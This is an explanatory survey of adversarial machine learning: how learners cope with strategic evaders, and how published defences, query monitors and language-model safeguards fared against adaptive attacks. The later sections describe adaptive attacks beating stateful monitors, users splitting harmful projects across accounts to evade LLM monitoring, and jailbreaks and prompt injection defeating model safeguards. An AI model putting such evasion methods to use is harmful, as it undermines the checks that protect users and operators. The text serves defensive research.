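In general, every mistake eliminates at least a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the remaining rules. If the learner wrongly accepts a file, at least that share of the rules accepted it, and she drops them all. The perfect rule isn't among them, since it rejects every file that this person can present. If she wrongly rejects someone, he had no acceptable file within reach. Each of the $\Delta+1$ files he could have presented, including his own, then had the support of less than $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the rules. So at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the rules reject all of those files, and she drops these rules. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

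$$(\Delta+2)\ln|\mathcal H|.$$

For the marketplace this limit is eight. It made three, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than $\Delta-1=3$ in this example.

If every rule makes mistakes, a weighted version of the vote makes at most $e(\Delta+2)(\ln|\mathcal H|+\text{OPT})$ mistakes, where OPT is the number the best rule makes. If everyone has ten disguises and the best rule is wrong about 1% of people, the long-run guarantee is an error rate of at most 33%, and no deterministic learner can guarantee less than 10% in every such case. With 40 disguises, the guarantee exceeds 100%. A spammer who can add any two words from a dictionary of 10,000 has about 50 million disguises, so these bounds are not useful for spam.

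### Which rules can be learned at all?

The number of disguises is a crude measure of difficulty. In *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024) find the exact number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. Their result holds for any list of rules and any manipulation graph, provided one of the rules is perfect. It builds on the Littlestone dimension, which gives this number when nobody can change their features. In that setting, an adversary waits for the learner's answer and then declares it wrong. The dimension is the number of times he can be sure of doing this while at least one rule still fits everything he has said.

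Disguises give the adversary more options. Someone the learner wrongly rejects shows his original file, but someone she wrongly accepts can show any file within his reach, and she can't tell which one he started with. The strategic version of the dimension accounts for every file he could show.

The number of mistakes can be tiny even when people have unlimited disguises. If everyone can present every file, a rule that accepts any file accepts everybody. The learner only has to find out whether to accept everyone or no one, which takes one mistake. But a perfect rule then exists only if everyone deserves the same label. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) proves a related result, that no algorithm can learn a class of rules from random examples for every possible set of disguises unless each rule in the class accepts everyone or rejects everyone.

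Disguises can also make simple rules complicated. Suppose there are 20 people and about a million files, one for each possible group of people, and only the members of a group can present its file. The class of rules that each accept a single file has a VC dimension of 1. But once people respond by presenting the accepted file if they can, these rules can admit any group among the 20, so the VC dimension rises to 20. With unlimited people, the VC dimension is infinite, and no finite number of examples is enough to learn the right rule.

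*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a learnable class can become unlearnable when evaders change their features, even if the costs of those changes are very simple. It also proves that suitable geometric structure prevents this. The second result is somewhat reassuring for linear filters with distance-based costs, but less so for malware or text, where the possible disguises lack such structure.

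### Randomising in public

The mail operator who could run only one check per message gained by hiding the result of her coin toss from spammers, but in the repeated game a learner can do better by revealing which rule she has drawn. Ahmadi and colleagues compared the two policies in 2023. If people know only the odds and the learner draws a rule after they respond, they can force her to make about $\Delta/2$ times as many mistakes as the best rule. If she draws first and shows them the rule, her average regret can shrink to zero.

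The learner gains by occasionally announcing that she will accept everyone. Nobody then has a reason to use a disguise, so she sees an original file and can work out how every candidate rule would have done. Hutton and colleagues noticed that she can learn as much from anyone she rejects, because people who can't pass don't disguise themselves either. Using both kinds of round, they reduce the regret from about $T^{3/4}(\ln T|\mathcal H|)^{1/4}$ to about $\sqrt{T\ln|\mathcal H|}$, the best possible rate even without disguises. For a million rounds ($T$) and 1,000 rules ($|\mathcal H|$), it falls from about 67,000 to 2,600, ignoring constant factors.

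The argument is simplest when one rule is perfect. In each round, the learner accepts everyone with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the remaining rules at random. Suppose a share $s$ of those rules would be wrong about the next person. A random rule then errs with probability $s$, while accepting everyone lets her eliminate exactly that share. People who are likely to cause mistakes are therefore also the most informative. The expected number of mistakes is at most

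$$pT+\frac{1-p}{p}\,\ln|\mathcal H|.$$

With 10,000 rounds, 1,000 rules and $p=0.026$, this limit is about 520 mistakes, however many disguises people have. The biased vote's limit is about 6,900 mistakes if everyone has 1,000 disguises. The advantage disappears over long enough runs. Hutton and colleagues prove that once $T$ exceeds $d\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension, randomised learners can't avoid on the order of $d\Delta$ mistakes in the worst case.

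A bank could not realistically announce that it will give one applicant in 38 a loan unconditionally. The proof also assumes that each person arrives before the learner draws her rule. If a fraudster could wait for the draw, he would apply whenever the bank was accepting everyone.

### Retraining until nothing changes

Many operators simply retrain on recent data and deploy the result. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses this habit for any model that influences the data it will later face, with strategic classification as a special case. Write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data after the operator deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. Repeated retraining follows the rule

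$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data that result from deploying it gives the same model back. Retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't shift too much when the model changes. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, $\beta$ a limit on how fast its slope changes, and $\varepsilon$ the furthest the data move per unit change in the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if this ratio is below 1. If the ratio is one half, ten retrainings reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

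If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The mail operator's loss was a count of mistakes, which changes in jumps rather than along a curve, and her threshold alternated between 0.4 and 0.6 for ever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier versions, rather than only the latest, converges for a broader class of problems.

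A model can be stable without being good. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a single feature $x$ equals −1 for legitimate mail and 1 for undisguised spam. The filter's score is $wx$, and the operator wants it to be −1 for legitimate mail and 1 for spam, with squared error as her loss. A spammer who lowers the feature by $d$ incurs a penalty of $d^2$. He wants to minimise his score plus this penalty, so he lowers the feature by $w/2$.

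With $w=1$, spammers lower the feature to 0.5, and the operator's average squared error is 0.125. When she retrains on this mail, the weight rises to 1.2, because disguised spam needs a larger weight to reach a score of 1. Spammers then lower the feature to 0.4, and after another round or two the weight settles at 1.207, where her error is 0.157. The best possible weight is 1, so she would have done better not to retrain. Retraining raises the error because it fits the weight to the current disguises without accounting for the further disguise that a larger weight provokes.

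In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) propose minimising the loss measured after people have responded, instead of looking for a stable point. They give conditions under which this loss is convex in the model's parameters, so standard methods can find its minimum. The operator has to measure or model how people react to different filters, which ordinary retraining doesn't require.

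### Who updates faster

An operator who keeps $w=1$ acts as the leader of a Stackelberg game, since she chooses a filter and waits for spammers to adapt. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If the operator rarely changes her filter, spammers have time to settle on their best response, and she leads. If she retrains much faster than they adapt, her filter adjusts to each disguise before they change it, so the spammers lead.

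In the example with one weight, suppose the spammers lead and foresee how the operator will retrain. They do best by lowering the feature to 0.385, which leaves her error at 0.165 and their score plus cost at 0.84. When she leads, her error is 0.125 and their total is 0.75, so both sides do better if she updates slowly and lets the spammers respond. But Zrnic and colleagues found standard learning problems in which both sides do better when the people being classified lead.

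The spammers can lead only if they act together. One sender among thousands barely affects the retrained filter, so he has no reason to moderate his disguise for the sake of the others. With many independent spammers, fast retraining is more likely to end at the stable weight, 1.207, than at the outcome the spammers would choose as a group.

### Declining to answer

A learner who may abstain can avoid many of the mistakes that an adversary would otherwise force on her. Surbhi Goel, Steve Hanneke, Shay Moran and Abhishek Shetty studied this in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). Natural inputs arrive at random, and an attacker may insert others at any time. The learner answers or abstains, then finds out the correct label, but not whether the input was natural. Abstaining counts as an error on natural inputs but is not penalised on the attacker's. She has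 to decide about each input as it arrives, unlike a defender who sees a whole test batch first.

Suppose a learner must judge whether doses of a drug are toxic, and the drug is toxic above some unknown dose. If she must always answer, an attacker can keep asking about the middle of the range she is unsure of and make her wrong every time. If she abstains throughout that range, she is never wrong. She abstains on the $t$-th natural question only if its dose is closer to the true threshold than all earlier natural doses on the same side, which has a probability of at most $2/t$. Over a million natural questions, she therefore makes at most about 29 unnecessary abstentions on average. The attacker's questions can only help her, because their answers can only narrow the uncertain range.

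With richer classes of rules, a learner this cautious would abstain on nearly every input. Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner answer when a mistake would remove much of her remaining uncertainty, and abstain otherwise. If she knows the distribution of natural inputs, her errors grow only as $d^2\log T$, where $d$ is now the VC dimension. When the distribution is unknown, their guarantees cover only special cases, such as classes with VC dimension 1.

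For a mail service, abstaining usually means sending a message to a human reviewer. The model assigns no penalty for abstaining on an attacker's message, but an attacker can send enough doubtful messages to overwhelm the reviewers.

### Keeping the random numbers hidden

Algorithms that rely on random choices can fail when their outputs reveal those choices. Computer scientists have studied this problem in streaming, where an algorithm summarises a long sequence of events using little memory. Suppose an operator wants to count the different network addresses connected to her service. She uses a secret random function to select 1% of all possible addresses, counts how many of those are connected and multiplies by 100.

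This works well if nobody reacts to the estimate. But an attacker who sees the estimate can connect from 100,000 addresses, one at a time, and disconnect each one that raises it. He ends up with about 99,000 connected addresses that the operator doesn't count, without ever learning her secret function.

Omri Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proposed a general defence in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020). The operator runs several copies of the algorithm, each with its own random numbers, but uses only one at a time. She keeps publishing the same figure until the current copy's estimate has moved by, say, 10%. Then she publishes a new figure and switches to a fresh copy that the attacker has learned nothing about. A count that grows from 1 to a million without ever falling rises by 10% about 145 times, so she needs about 145 copies. If addresses can also disconnect,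 an attacker can push the count up and down until the operator runs out of copies.

In the same year, Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues reduced the number of copies needed by using differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about personal data. It guarantees that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any published result. They treat each copy's random numbers as a record and publish a noisy median of the copies' answers, so the attacker learns too little about most copies to choose inputs that fool them. The number of copies grows roughly with the square root of the number of changes. For 145 changes the square root is about 12, although other factors in the formula can cancel the saving when there are so few changes.

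Cryptography reduces the resources needed to count distinct items when items are only added, never removed. The operator first passes each item through a keyed pseudorandom function, as with the keyed Bloom filter, so every new item gets a fresh random position regardless of what the attacker has seen.

All of these methods protect a statistic computed over many inputs. They can help a spam filter that uses such a statistic, for example the number of different senders of the same message, but they don't stop a spammer from finding one wording that the filter mislabels.

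### Assumptions that real evaders break

The mistake bounds require the learner to know which disguises are possible, but Vorobeychik notes that the usual distance measures capture attackers' real constraints poorly. Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) relax this requirement by giving the learner a list of possible manipulation graphs, one of which may be right. The mistake bound then depends on the disguises in all the graphs combined. Hutton and colleagues cite a proof that, if the learner knows nothing about the disguises, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules instead of its logarithm.

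Most of the algorithms also rely on people changing their features only when it gets them accepted. Shao and colleagues show that if people may also change them when it doesn't, a deterministic learner can make about $k_{\text{in}}$ times as many mistakes, whether the rule is public or hidden. An applicant has little reason to waste effort like this, but a spammer with a million messages can sacrifice some of them to mislead the learner and profit from the rest. The models don't capture this motive, because they assume that each person cares about one decision and then leaves.

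The learner also has to find out after every round whether its decision was correct. A marketplace may hear about a fraud only months later, when a customer complains, and it rarely learns whether a seller it turned away was honest. The biased vote would eliminate no rules after a wrongful rejection that nobody reported.

Even a learner who meets every condition is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best fixed rule in her list. If new tricks keep appearing and every fixed rule misses 40% of the spam, a filter that also misses 40% has zero regret.

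## How have adaptive defences fared against adaptive attackers in tests and in use?

Most published defences against evasion did well in their designers' own tests but much worse once somebody designed an attack specifically against them. Evidence from real use is scarcer, and it is harder to interpret because operators can count the attacks they block but not the ones they miss.

### Published defences, tested again

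In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues beat thirteen defences, nearly all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. The designers had often reused attacks that had beaten older defences without adjusting them to the new ones. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks assumed full knowledge of each defence and needed only well-known tools.

One of the thirteen defences made a network's output jump erratically as the input changed, to make its gradient useless to an attacker. Its designers reported that an adversarially trained version labelled 50.0% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. An attack built for the defence reduced this to 0.16%, so adding the defence had removed the protection that adversarial training gives by itself. Another defence was supposed to detect 71.4% of altered images, but it detected none of those made by a new attack and still flagged some unaltered images by mistake.

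No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, because somebody has to study each defence and work out where it might fail. They say the original tests hadn't shown the worth of the ideas behind the defences, but they don't claim those ideas are worthless. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have beaten more than 50 defences from leading venues.

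### Defences that adapt to each input

When an input arrives, some defences clean it up before classifying it or adjust the network to suit it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of these on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knew everything about the defence except its random numbers. Each row of the table is one defence, and the last column gives the accuracy of the same network without that defence.

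| Time per image, compared with the network alone | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Accuracy under attack, re-tested | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
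| 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

(The defence that takes 59 times as long faced smaller changes than the others, up to 2/255 per colour value instead of 8/255.)

Four of the defences made a fairly robust network slightly worse, and one made no difference. The other four improved networks that had little or no robustness, but the best reached only 33.7%, far below what a good adversarially trained network achieves on its own.

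At least one reported figure was too high because of an error in the test. The fastest defence's designers tested it on images that an attack had produced for the unprotected network. But the attack software returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the unprotected network, so most of the test images were unaltered. On 1,000 images, the defence's accuracy in this test is 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues made sure that the attack had altered every image.

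Testing has remained difficult since then. *ADBM* (2024) found that even the adaptive tests of the image-cleaning defence DiffPure had been insufficient. A reliable test has to compute gradients through the whole cleaning process and average them over many random draws, which takes a lot of computation. The DiffPure results of Lucas and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the effect of fixing the noise than about DiffPure's robustness.

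Software agents that read web pages show the same pattern. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), the attacker supplies the content of a shopping page and alters it to mislead the agent. When the defence was to compress the page image, the agent's accuracy fell from 40.0% against attackers who didn't know about the defence to 8.3% against those who did. When the defence was to add random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small (the interval around the 8.3% is 1.7% to 16.7%), but the drop is much too large to be chance.

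### What a certificate is worth

New attacks can't refute a proof, so a defence that has one should escape this cycle. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) accept the proofs but argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that they don't yet make a system secure.

Take randomised smoothing, the vote among noisy copies of an image. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a share $p_1$ of the copies get the most common label and a share $p_2$ get the runner-up. Leaving aside the allowance for sampling error, the label then can't change within a distance

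$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 90% and 10%, $r$ is $1.28\sigma$.

Suppose somebody has altered a photograph of a stop sign so that 90% of its noisy copies are classified as "speed limit". The system issues the same certificate, $1.28\sigma$, for the wrong label. The certificate guarantees that small further changes won't alter the label, but not that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be certified on all of them.

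A certificate helps an operator who knows how much an attacker can change an image. If that limit is below the certified radius $r$, the original image would have received the same label, so the attack can't have caused the error. But real attackers rarely keep to such a limit, and a certificate for small pixel changes usually doesn't cover rotation. Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them, because he can skip searching within the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore want operators to show certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop other precautions.

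Certificates are more useful before deployment. On test images with known labels, they identify a share of images that no attack within the stated distance can make the classifier mislabel, which no test with a particular attack can show.

### Watching the sequence of queries

Many queries in a black-box attack are slight variations on the same image. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for these variations.

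An early detector, by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, compared each query with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and banned the account if the match was too close. Attackers can evade a ban by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) adds that this detector clears its memory after each detection and so catches only a small proportion of the queries in an attack.

Blacklight instead pools queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints from segments of the image, and rejects a query if too many of its fingerprints match those of an earlier query. It stopped every standard attack its designers tried. It has to clear its stored fingerprints about once a day, but they estimate that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

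In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then tested Blacklight and three other monitors, including one for industrial malware. The monitors stayed on throughout, and the attackers knew nothing about the classifier, not even whether it had a monitor. Adapting the attacks to the monitor's responses raised their success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. As with the filters that Lowd and Meek studied, every rejection reveals a little about the rule. The attacks also succeeded most of the time against several modified monitors.

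In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) responded with a monitor that examines the whole query history instead of only the closest match. It links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attacker tries many variations around one point, moves a step and tries many more, so the linked queries tend to form a tree. Ordinary queries do not form this pattern. The attack that had beaten the older monitors succeeded 4.08% of the time against this one, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against another monitor. The new monitor's false-positive rate was 0.04%.

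These figures deserve some caution. The adaptive strategies that Li and colleagues describe and test were designed to avoid looking too similar to any one earlier query, and an attacker who knew about the tree would also try to disguise its shape. Blacklight's 0% also came from attacks that didn't suit it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that nobody can reliably measure how much a monitor improves robustness or reduces accuracy without a properly adaptive attacker.

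A newer monitor also tracks how the classifier's confidence changes from query to query. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that it caught every attack in mixed traffic with a false-positive rate of 0.06, compared with 0.42 for earlier monitors. A rate of 0.06 still means about one false alarm for every 17 harmless cases. The monitor adds a random salt when it computes similarity, a small secret like those in keyed classifiers.

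All these monitors rely on the attacker experimenting on the system itself, and Li and colleagues assume he has no other source of information. The monitors offer little protection against an attacker who builds an altered image on a substitute model and submits it once.

Users of language models can similarly split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several accounts. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups each new request with related earlier ones from any account and sends suspicious groups to a second model for review. In tests on simulated cyberattacks, with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught 75.0% and wrongly flagged 2.72%.

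The advantage shrank when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by a hundred to one, and the ratio in a real service is probably much higher. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would have to handle at least 23,500 false alarms. The paper concludes that monitoring across accounts helps catch such campaigns but doesn't solve the problem.

### Rotating among models

In a moving-target defence, the operator keeps several classifiers and regularly changes which one is used, hoping that an attack tuned to one will fail on the next.

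In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues tested a simple randomised defence on five datasets, including phishing pages and records of mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. They trained 50 classifiers, each on a random half of the features, and gave each input a label with a probability equal to the share of classifiers that voted for that label. This is equivalent to picking one of the 50 at random and using its label. The attacker could only submit inputs and see whether the system accepted them.

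Against an attacker who ignored the randomness, it reduced successful evasions by 22.9% on average. Most of this benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for the randomness, and the difference from an ordinary majority vote shrank to 5.1%. The attacker then had to send more queries, which makes evasion harder if the operator limits them. The retry problem applies here too, as it does to any rotation that lets the attacker keep trying.

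In 2023, Aqib Rashid and Jose Such published a broader test of several recent moving-target defences for Android and Windows malware detectors. They reported high rates of evasion under several assumptions about what the attacker knows, and found that attackers could discover important settings of the defences. This agrees with Dbouk and Shanbhag's calculation that a mixture helps only to the extent that its members have different weaknesses, since detectors trained on the same malware tend to share many weaknesses.

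### Retraining on a stream of attacks

An operator who expects evasion to succeed eventually can focus on detecting it and retraining quickly. The main difficulty is getting labels, since someone has to inspect an input to determine its true class.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes a defence that needs fewer labels. The operator splits the features into two sets and trains one classifier on each. One classifier answers users, while the other stays hidden. An attacker who probes the system learns to imitate the features that affect its answers, but not those used by the hidden classifier, so the two classifiers begin to disagree. When disagreement rises sharply, the operator has a batch of recent inputs labelled and retrains both classifiers if the labels show that accuracy has fallen.

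The paper simulates five cycles of attack and defence on each of four datasets. In every cycle, the attacker probes the current classifier for 9,000 inputs and then attacks it for 10,000. These are the results for phishing pages. Half of the inputs are malicious, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Policy | Accuracy over five cycles | Share of inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 50.7% | 0% |
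| Retrain when more inputs are borderline | 62.4% | 2% |
| Retrain when the hidden classifier disagrees | 94.7% | 5% |
| Label everything and retrain when accuracy falls | 95.7% | 100% |

The usual warning sign, a rise in borderline inputs, failed because the simulated attacker sent only inputs he was confident about. Using the hidden classifier worked almost as well as labelling every input.

Sethi and colleagues explain why a stricter filter can make retraining harder. On an artificial dataset with ten features, a filter that accepted only inputs very similar to known legitimate ones let through 4% of attacks, while an ordinary filter let through 99%. But a separate group of classifiers flagged 28% of the attacks that beat the ordinary filter as odd, and none of those that beat the strict one. To get past the strict filter, the attacker had in effect learned what a legitimate input looks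 like. This leaves the operator no easy way to notice the attacks or to separate them from legitimate inputs when retraining.

The simulation favoured the defender in several ways. Legitimate inputs never changed, correct labels were available on request, and the attacker learned only from the system's answers. A real phisher could train his own classifier on published phishing pages and find out that the hidden features matter too. According to the paper, an attacker might also combine what he learns over several cycles if the operator reshuffles the features each time. Keeping the same split avoids this, but it lowered accuracy by about two points on average.

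Defences have done less well in tests on real malware. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner reported that the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. The researchers then had analysts label a limited number of new apps, chosen by the detector, and retrained it regularly. This cut the share of missed malware to 9%, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

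The apps in this test came from real developers, some of whom were certainly trying to avoid detection, but they were not responding to this particular detector, which they had never encountered. Harmless apps also change, and new kinds of malware appear for reasons unrelated to detection. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 therefore measures how fast the whole population of apps changes, and it can't be used to tell how much of the change was evasion.

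### How quickly evaders respond in the field

In a 2013 study of merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts to spammers, Kurt Thomas and several colleagues knew when the defence changed and could observe how the merchants responded. They bought accounts from 27 merchants for months, learned to recognise how each merchant registered them, and worked with Twitter to suspend nearly all the accounts they could trace. About nine in ten of the accounts they bought immediately afterwards were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later, the proportion had fallen to about half.

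The update worked very well at first but lost much of its effect within two weeks. This is better evidence about adaptation than any simulation, because the merchants had money at stake and chose their own methods. But it covers only one intervention in one market. Twitter had also acted against the merchants' old stock as well as new registrations, so part of the loss of effect may only reflect merchants restocking.

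*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest et al., 2020) tracked real phishing campaigns and found that the average one lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Security companies detected it about nine hours after the first victim's visit. A filter retrained once a day would often be updated only after a campaign had ended. Attackers therefore don't have to wait for an update and study it, because they can replace each page before the defence catches up.

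### Updating the safeguards of language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that adaptive attacks beat twelve recent defences for language models, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers of most of these defences had claimed attack success rates near zero.

There may be fewer such re-tests in future. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues that attacks on large models take so much computation that many outside researchers lack the means or the incentive to check a published defence. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) adds that a successful attack is now harder to define, because people can disagree about whether an answer gives real help with something harmful, whereas a misclassified photograph of a cat is plainly an error.

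Since no safeguard has proved unbeatable, some developers try to repair theirs quickly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues assume that the developer has seen just one example of each new jailbreaking strategy. A language model then generates many similar examples, and the developer trains an input classifier to block them. The best version cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15.

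The gap between those two factors gives some idea of how far the repair carries over to new attacks. But the variants existed before the repair, so the test measures how well the classifier generalises from one example, not how long it would hold up against attackers who study the repaired version. The developer also has to notice a jailbreak before responding to it, which is easier when people post it publicly than when they keep it private.

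Other researchers generate the attacks themselves. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Mickel Liu and colleagues train one model as both attacker and defender. It writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, replies to them, and receives opposite rewards for the two tasks. At an equilibrium of this game, no prompt the attacker could write would get a harmful reply. The training produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender, and a more robust defender than training against a fixed attacker.

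Such training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, since self-play can cycle as adversarial training can. Liu and colleagues also measured robustness mainly on existing collections of harmful prompts, which don't change in response to the trained model. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) goes further in theory, with a defender that searches ahead through possible conversations for attacks and blocks them in advance.

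Developers run similar loops on their own products. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described how it tests successive versions of its Gemini models with attacks that adapt to each version. The attacks plant instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf. Several defences that worked against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for such weaknesses in its browsing agent. When the attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent against it and released an update. OpenAI also said this kind of attack is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both accounts show that the loop sometimes finds real weaknesses before the public does, but they don't show how many weaknesses outsiders find first.

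The most detailed record of a safeguard over several rounds comes from Anthropic, which uses classifiers to screen requests to its Claude models and their answers. It trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, so it can change the list and retrain when a new kind of attack appears. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every question in a forbidden set. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

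Anthropic retrained the classifiers to refuse less and, in February 2025, invited the public to attack the new version. Within a week, four of 339 participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published the next generation of classifiers in January 2026. In 1,700 hours of testing, no one got a model protected by them to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

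Ordinary users also faced fewer refusals over the same period. The version from early 2025 refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic, while its successor refused 0.05%. Anthropic measured these rates in deployment, but the evidence of resistance to jailbreaks comes from organised tests, in which volunteers and paid attackers had limited time and a fixed set of questions. People who actually want the forbidden answers may be more patient, and they have no reason to report their success.

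Outside testers have also reported progress, with the same limits. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.
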